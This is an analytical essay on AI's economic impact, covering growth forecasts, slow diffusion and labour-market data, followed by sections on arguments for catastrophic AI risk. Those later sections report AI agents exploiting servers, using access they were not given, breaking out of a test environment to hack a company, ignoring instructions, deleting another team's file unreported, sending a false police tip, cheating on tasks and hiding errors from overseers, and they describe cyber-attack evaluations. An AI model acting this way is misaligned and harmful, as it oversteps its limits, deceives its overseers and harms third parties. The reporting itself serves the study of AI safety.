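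Updating the inputs raises the estimate a lot, but not enough to imply explosive growth. If AI could do 40% of tasks and saved 39% of their cost, with firms still automating only a quarter of them, productivity would rise by about 4% in ten years. If firms automated all of them, it would rise by about 16%, or 1.5% a year. But the calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research or adds billions of workers. The case for explosive growth starts from that possibility, so this calculation can't settle whether the case is right.

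Acemoglu has not raised his forecast. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Acemoglu's estimates as a productivity gain of about 0.55% over ten years and a rise in GDP of 1% or 1.5%. Acemoglu has since called his figure for automated work "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'*. He accepts that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things.

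He also doubts that agents will take over whole jobs. Digital Today reports his example of an X-ray technician, whose job combines 30 different tasks. Inc. Russia reports another example, the dictation software he has used since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version advertised 99% accuracy, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter, and checking has become the bottleneck. This is a fair description of a lot of office work with AI, but the argument would weaken if models became reliable enough that people stopped checking.

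Sceptics use Acemoglu's estimate to argue about policy as well as growth. The columnist Jason Riley cites it in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies* to argue that AI doesn't justify "draconian regulations". Acemoglu does not treat low growth as a reason to stop worrying. In a social media exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he warned that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" and that the dangers to watch for depend on whether he is right.

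Because of bottlenecks, some of AI's dangers could arrive before its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to growth while other tasks still need people, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Physical limits and human-made services

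Some things would stay scarce even if AI could do every task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists energy, chips and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres among economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who make this argument rarely say how much growth these limits would allow, and the two try to estimate it themselves.

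By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed land in proportion and nobody learned to use land more efficiently, output could still grow nearly 70-fold, enough for sixteen years of growth at 30% a year. That would mean building over every farm and forest, so the practical ceiling is presumably much lower. Even a tenfold increase would allow almost nine years of growth at that rate.

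The speed of construction is a harder objection to answer, because even if the limits to growth are distant, a country still has to wait for its power plants to be built. Erdil and Besiroglu use China to judge how fast an economy can expand. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at 15%, so explosive growth would require twice the fastest rate on record. They think AI could help close the gap. They also consider limits that nobody has thought of yet. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared during that time. A simple extrapolation gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. After examining the likely candidates, they settle on a much lower probability but don't rule one out.

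Research also has physical limits. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the scientists are. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for cheap AI workers doesn't depend on new technology, so slow experiments matter less for output. They would still delay anything that depends on new discoveries, such as cures.

People may also want some services from other people. They still pay to watch human chess champions, though computers play better, and many would prefer a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu treat these preferences as another value of f. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of tasks, in which case GDP could still rise a thousandfold or more at an elasticity of 0.7. If the share were 25% and the elasticity one third, GDP would rise eightfold. The share could be much larger, since care and service jobs already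 employ almost half of the workforce. However, a preference for human therapists would limit only what people buy, not the growth of chip production or military power, which matter more for safety.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast annual growth in American GDP over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They then repeated the forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. The table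 gives the median answers.

| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | To 2030, rapid progress | To 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Models have improved much since they answered, and they might give a higher figure now. But even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would typically forecast only 3.5% growth for 2050, which is far from explosive. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among experts came mostly from their views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from their views of how soon it would arrive.

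The economists' job forecasts resemble the town of hairdressers. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect care and service work to grow to 57% of the labour force by 2050. They were also much less certain in that scenario, and the median economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but no adjustment can show how the other 97% of the experts contacted would have answered.

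Some economists expect AI to advance very quickly but doubt that economic growth will explode soon. Jones, as summarized by Conversable Economist (2026), thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects its effects to be modest for a decade or two. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they call annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with industry forecasts, such as the 10% to 15% a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could bring. Their baseline would still double the economy in about sixteen years, roughly twice as fast as the economists in the survey expect.

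## How long it takes for AI to change the economy

Even AI that could do most jobs would change the economy only as fast as people put it to use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They argue that the economic effects would be gradual even if AI research sped up without limit, because most of the delay comes after a new model exists.

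### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through society, which can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. The table combines their essay with Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*.

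| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and hardware can run short |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People take time to learn and to change their habits |
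| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

A high benchmark score is evidence of progress only at the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. The work that would change the profession most if AI could do it, such as preparing legal filings, is also the hardest to test, because reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a filing good.

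Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, is their main example of a product that passed its tests and then failed. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. It had no such clue for patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet. The tool was an older kind of AI, which learns from a fixed list of inputs, so its failure is only modest evidence about today's models. But chatbot developers have missed obvious problems too. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to talk to it for more than a few turns.

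Organisations may avoid new methods altogether where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

The need for safety can slow learning, as it did with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, became better than any human at chess within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but that took more than two decades. Unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can hurt people, so companies could expand their road tests only a little at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents that book travel or deal with customers to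 face a milder version of this problem. Agents may also have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

Their main historical case is electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric dynamos barely affected American productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saved little by switching to electricity. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently. No one knew in advance how best to do this, so each industry had to experiment.

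### What would count against a forecast of decades

A forecast that spans decades is hard to test after a year and a half. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) describes an exchange with the team behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends heavily on what people and governments choose to do. They also told readers not to change their minds about the thesis because of one disappointing model or one breakthrough. Most readers will find that reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to refute.

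They do predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that people already come close to the best possible performance at these tasks. Elections depend partly on chance, which more thinking can't remove, whereas extra calculation keeps helping in chess.

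Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting may soon get a proper test. If the trend measured by the Forecasting Research Institute continues, language models will match superforecasters by about the middle of 2027, although the prediction would be wrong only if models then became clearly better. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to check, because researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk someone into ruining themselves. In the experiments Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, people who were persuaded by a model lost at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and many people would donate that anyway.

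Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, for example, even though everyone can see what the delay costs. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would not thereby get a new control system through procurement. (Their view that people can control AI without solving misalignment rests on separate arguments, and they accept that a reader could agree with one and not the other.)

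### How AI could spread faster than electricity

AI needs no new wiring, so anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day a company releases it, and employees can start using AI at work before their employer has a policy on it. In the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander cited a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models, so it doesn't show what share of all doctors do this.

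Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Giving millions of people access to a model is easy, but its effect on the economy depends on how often they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI in some form, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

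Those figures are two years old, and individual doctors have since found more personal uses. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, describes a Stanford physician who rehearses with a chatbot before talking to a dying patient about a feeding tube, which no hospital committee has to approve. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives more systematic evidence from a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI at work, roughly double what researchers would predict from the tasks in their jobs. Among medical secretaries, only 17% did, against a prediction of 61%. Workers with some freedom over how they do their jobs seem to adopt AI without waiting for approval. Workers adopt it much less in jobs that involve sensitive records or where errors have serious consequences, as Narayanan and Kapoor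 would expect.

Agents could also do much of the adapting themselves. An agent can read a firm's files and messages, work out how the staff do a task, and write software to connect itself to the firm's old systems. If agents became reliable at this, they would automate part of the reorganisation, which took decades when people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

AI agents weren't very reliable at the start of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports a December and January survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by an institute that the AI company Glean sponsors. The workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they also spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. Over a third of sessions failed outright. Workers lost time finding the right files and explaining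 things that nobody had written down, which is the problem an adaptive agent would have to solve. Today's agents are considerably better, so these figures probably overstate how unreliable they are now. Better agents still couldn't change a licensing law or settle a dispute between two departments over who is in charge.

AI companies themselves are the third exception, and I find no good answer to it in the case for slow diffusion.

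AI companies can use AI in their own work without persuading a hospital or regulator, their records are already digital, and their staff build the tools. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, while most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. A few companies could therefore automate much of their research while the rest of the economy hardly changed.

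Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research matters little, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They can also cite their own experiment, in which agents failed to produce acceptable papers on open-ended research questions. But a company that gives agents access to its code and computers has deployed them, even if it never sells them. This kind of internal use is weaker support for expecting explosive growth soon, because better models inside an AI company don't raise GDP much until people outside it use them.

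### How much people use AI at work

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of working-age Americans every quarter. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week by the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours.

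Time savings would take more than twenty years to reach 10% of work hours if they kept growing by the same amount each year, but roughly eight if they kept growing by about 20% a year. Less than two years of data is too little to show which kind of growth is happening, and the figures depend on workers' own guesses about how much time they save.

Equitable Growth describes AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that the time it takes to learn to use AI is one of the things slowing adoption, and that use will deepen even if models stop improving.

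A small group of workers already saves far more time with AI than everyone else. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer. More than half of the workers did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, so if everyone could save that much, output per hour might rise by around 25% without better models. Many people couldn't, because jobs like nursing and driving include less work that a language model can take over, and the biggest savers tend to be well-paid, educated and senior.

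The share of euro-area workers who use AI at work has doubled in two years, from 26% to 52%, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). European Central Bank economists estimate that AI saves about 3.8% of all working hours. They caution that saving time doesn't necessarily raise productivity, since workers who finish early may not produce more, and their employers may have no more work for them. AI adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to a separate estimate by researchers at the bank.

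### GDP, productivity and jobs

AI has so far raised American GDP mainly through construction and share prices. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, annual spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Most of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices led people to spend more, which brought the total increase to about 0.6%.

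These figures measure spending, not what AI can do. An equally expensive boom in useless machines would have raised GDP by about as much in the short run. Furman leaves out any gains from using AI, and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that he earlier attributed roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related capital. That estimate describes which spending grew, while the 0.3% figure compares the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom, and subtracts imports.

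Some experts think the productivity gains have already begun. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported one expert's view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". This view draws on the J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms spend time and money on learning and reorganising, and rises later (CBS News, *How much time does AI save at work?*). Researchers at MIT have found such a dip among manufacturers that adopted AI.

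The 2025 data only weakly support a liftoff. The Economist estimated productivity growth of about 1.9% that year, slightly below the long-run average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, used a higher figure of about 2.5% in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, but found that the apparent boom disappeared after adjusting for the business cycle. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, think the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and they expect most of the transition to be still ahead.

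The labour market has changed more visibly. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

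AI could in principle account for the whole gap. In a workforce of about 165 million, saving 2.2% of work hours frees up the equivalent of 3.6 million workers. But employers would have had to respond to much of that saving by hiring fewer people, and nobody has shown that they did. The decline also began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do very little office work. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Their figures on entry-level jobs are more suggestive of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

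### Why mathematics moved so much faster

In about three years, AI has gone from struggling with arithmetic to settling famous mathematical problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* says that in 2025 the best models were about level with the top high-school math competitors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by a single internal model. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, they settled 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list. The model usually worked from a single prompt and averaged three hours of computing per solution. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

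These results are compatible with a sluggish economy because mathematics avoids almost every delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A computer can check a proof, so the model can find out clearly whether it has succeeded. Nobody has to run a clinical trial or reorganise a firm. Failures also do little harm. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and most attempts evidently failed, but they wasted only computing time. A hospital couldn't accept an AI doctor that failed that often, even if its successes were brilliant.

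One of the October results shows that an invention can be far from a useful product. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes up most of the world's computing power. The model found a method in which the number of steps grows as the 2.25th power of the grid's width, compared with the third power for the method taught in school. Yet Zvi quotes a commentator who knew of no practical case in which the new method was faster. Even mathematicians will need time to absorb the October results. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reports that many of the papers run to more than 100 pages.

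The results weaken some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims. They expected AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and mathematical research now looks like one of those tasks. They also doubted that AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI, but OpenAI's model did most of this work without a human partner. Their argument about slow diffusion is unaffected, because they had allowed for sudden advances in AI methods.

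In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel asked Sanderson, a mathematics educator, whether many jobs could still resist automation by the time AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. AI has since solved at least two of them, and many jobs have so far resisted automation. For example, Thompson reported in May 2026 that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, although Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists and that AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the list of tasks it contains. He does not attribute the trend to any known skill at which radiologists outperform AI.

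### What each side expects next

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They think businesses will want this oversight without much prompting from government, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They expect hospitals and other high-stakes users to remain slow to adopt AI, and the economy to change over decades.

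People who expect a faster transition put more weight on what happens inside AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself recursively by 2028, according to Thompson. On this view, economic statistics could look normal until shortly before a large change.

Another year of ordinary GDP growth would therefore be consistent with both views. A sharp rise in the share of work hours that AI saves would be more informative, especially if it came from ordinary firms rather than only from the 9% of workers who already save the most. If agents learned new workplaces with little human help, the comparison with electricity would be much weaker. If agents kept improving at mathematics and programming while time savings rose by only a third of a percentage point a year, Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable would look about right.

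## How powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and where sceptics see the argument fail

Slow adoption limits how much AI adds to the economy, but a system doesn't have to be in every office to be dangerous. The usual argument for serious risk makes no claim about growth. It has six steps:

1. Companies build AI systems that pursue goals over long tasks.
2. Training rewards whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developer meant.
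3. The people overseeing a system can't reliably tell the difference.
4. The system becomes more capable and gains access to things that matter.
5. The defences against it fail.
6. Nobody can undo the harm.

A sceptic needs to refute only one of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable and that some models already deceive people, so they focus their objections on the fourth and fifth steps. Deliberate misuse of an obedient system could cause a catastrophe without the first three steps.

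### Goals and obstacles

A chatbot that answers one question has little opportunity to do harm on its own. An agent may work for hours, and customers want it to try another approach when the first fails. The same persistence can lead it to bypass a limit that someone set on purpose.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server and exploited the flaw to finish its calculations there. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the last step of an online form, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.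 Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to persistence and judged the real-world impact minimal.

None of these systems appears to have pursued a goal beyond finishing its task. People who worry about catastrophe argue that even an ordinary task can be enough to cause one. Money, computing power and access make almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable agent could have a reason to seek them whatever its task. The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that current agents seek more power than a task requires.

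In the closest case, an unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions into the notes it writes for itself, including one to disregard its own constraints. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI found 27 affected notes. Such notes could carry an aim from one task to the next, but 27 of them from one model fall far short of a lasting plan.

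### Training for the score

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model fools the grader, training reinforces that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that scored points by hitting targets and learned to circle the same ones indefinitely instead of finishing the race.

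Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December to measure how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report this.

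The table gives results for eight of the 20 models, including four reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
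| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, which is good evidence that developers can make agents cheat much less. This supports the view that misalignment is an engineering problem. But an agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million runs would still cheat 8,000 times. Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of what agents do, and test designers can count only the cheating they know how to recognise.

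Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents that chase a single score over long periods to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The circling boat, for example, never finished its race. But a group of OpenAI's agents pursued an equally pointless aim very competently. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how they broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

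Reward hacking would be more worrying if it led to worse behaviour in other settings. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes Anthropic's November 2025 study, in which researchers trained an experimental model on coding tasks from the development of Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. InternetUA reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern in August 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents Gray Swan's figures as a warning of this kind. The 2025 experiment shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but because it used an experimental model, it doesn't show how often this happens in products.

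### What overseers can see

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI found that a development version of GPT-5.6 Sol had written hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users.

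Companies have also overlooked misbehaviour that no model was hiding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further case as serious. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, weeks later. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports two incidents that OpenAI rated critical but took months to discover or disclose.

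Delays like these are fairly easy to fix, because a company that searches its records sooner will find more. Deliberate concealment is harder to fix. In what researchers call deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during testing and pursues other aims once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can inspect the inside of a model, which no employer can do with an employee, and can use other AI systems to detect deception.

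No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so people increasingly have to trust AI to inspect AI, and that AI may share the faults of the system it inspects. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes a new framework for reporting misalignment that OpenAI set up in September. The company said at the time that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

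Published incidents can't show how common misbehaviour is. OpenAI warned that its cases don't indicate frequency, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. It later explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

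### Ability and access

AISI's tests show how quickly models have become better at breaking into computer networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

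AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models have now done so. The table takes the number of successful runs from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
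|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI gave them only that goal and had not planted a way in. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

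Conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that public versions have. The network ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intruder. An important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had only the security updates available before September 2026. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

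The lack of human defenders is probably the most important of these conditions, since an intruder who experiments for 15 hours gives a security team many chances to notice. How much the router error matters depends on the attacker, because a criminal would still have to get into the network, while an agent that a company has put to work is already inside.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

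Other tests also show rapid progress, with some limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or growing less than threefold a year.

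For Narayanan and Kapoor, the important question is whether AI's capabilities give it power, meaning the ability to change its environment. They think people can prevent that even if the capabilities grow indefinitely. One method is the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. Organisations can also monitor what an agent does and install automatic cut-offs.

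In 2026, however, agents sometimes obtained access that nobody had meant to give them. An OpenAI system answering a routine question found a programming key online and used it without permission. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly. Better security at the affected organisations would have prevented both incidents, but relying on that makes safety depend on every organisation an agent can reach, as well as on the one that runs it.

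### Defences and irreversible harm

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its training did not prevent this, and Anthropic took 72 days to find out. But the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the department's crime centre.

This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to work. They put the main defences outside the model, such as email filters, well-secured infrastructure and financial controls, which also protect against human criminals. These defences come in layers, so if one fails another may hold, and they help whether an AI system has gone wrong or is doing what a criminal asked.

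A spam filter is much less useful against an AI system that finds a new way in. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will have powerful AI too, and can use it to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. Whether that works depends on how fast organisations can act. Haigh advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to replace exposed systems they can't update. Hospitals and other organisations that are slow to adopt AI will probably be slow to adopt AI defences too, while criminals can adopt AI without procurement delays.

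The last step of the argument has the least evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 reports) severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post them, so the percentages could be far from typical. Irreversible harm to a user can mean lost files, but no known incident has come close to irreversible harm to humanity, such as a pandemic that nobody could contain or AI systems that nobody could switch off.

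AI companies have tried to judge this risk directly. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed that summer. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Today's models are much more capable, so that judgement doesn't apply to them.

People who expect catastrophe reply that the last step can't be safely tested in advance. They argue that a company can learn from a deleted file because it survives the deletion, while humanity might not survive the last step. This is a good reason not to wait for direct evidence, but it also means that anyone arguing that the last step could happen has to extrapolate from much milder failures.

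### When a person supplies the bad aim

Misuse requires a capable system, someone who wants to do harm, and defences that fail. Developers try to block it by training models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

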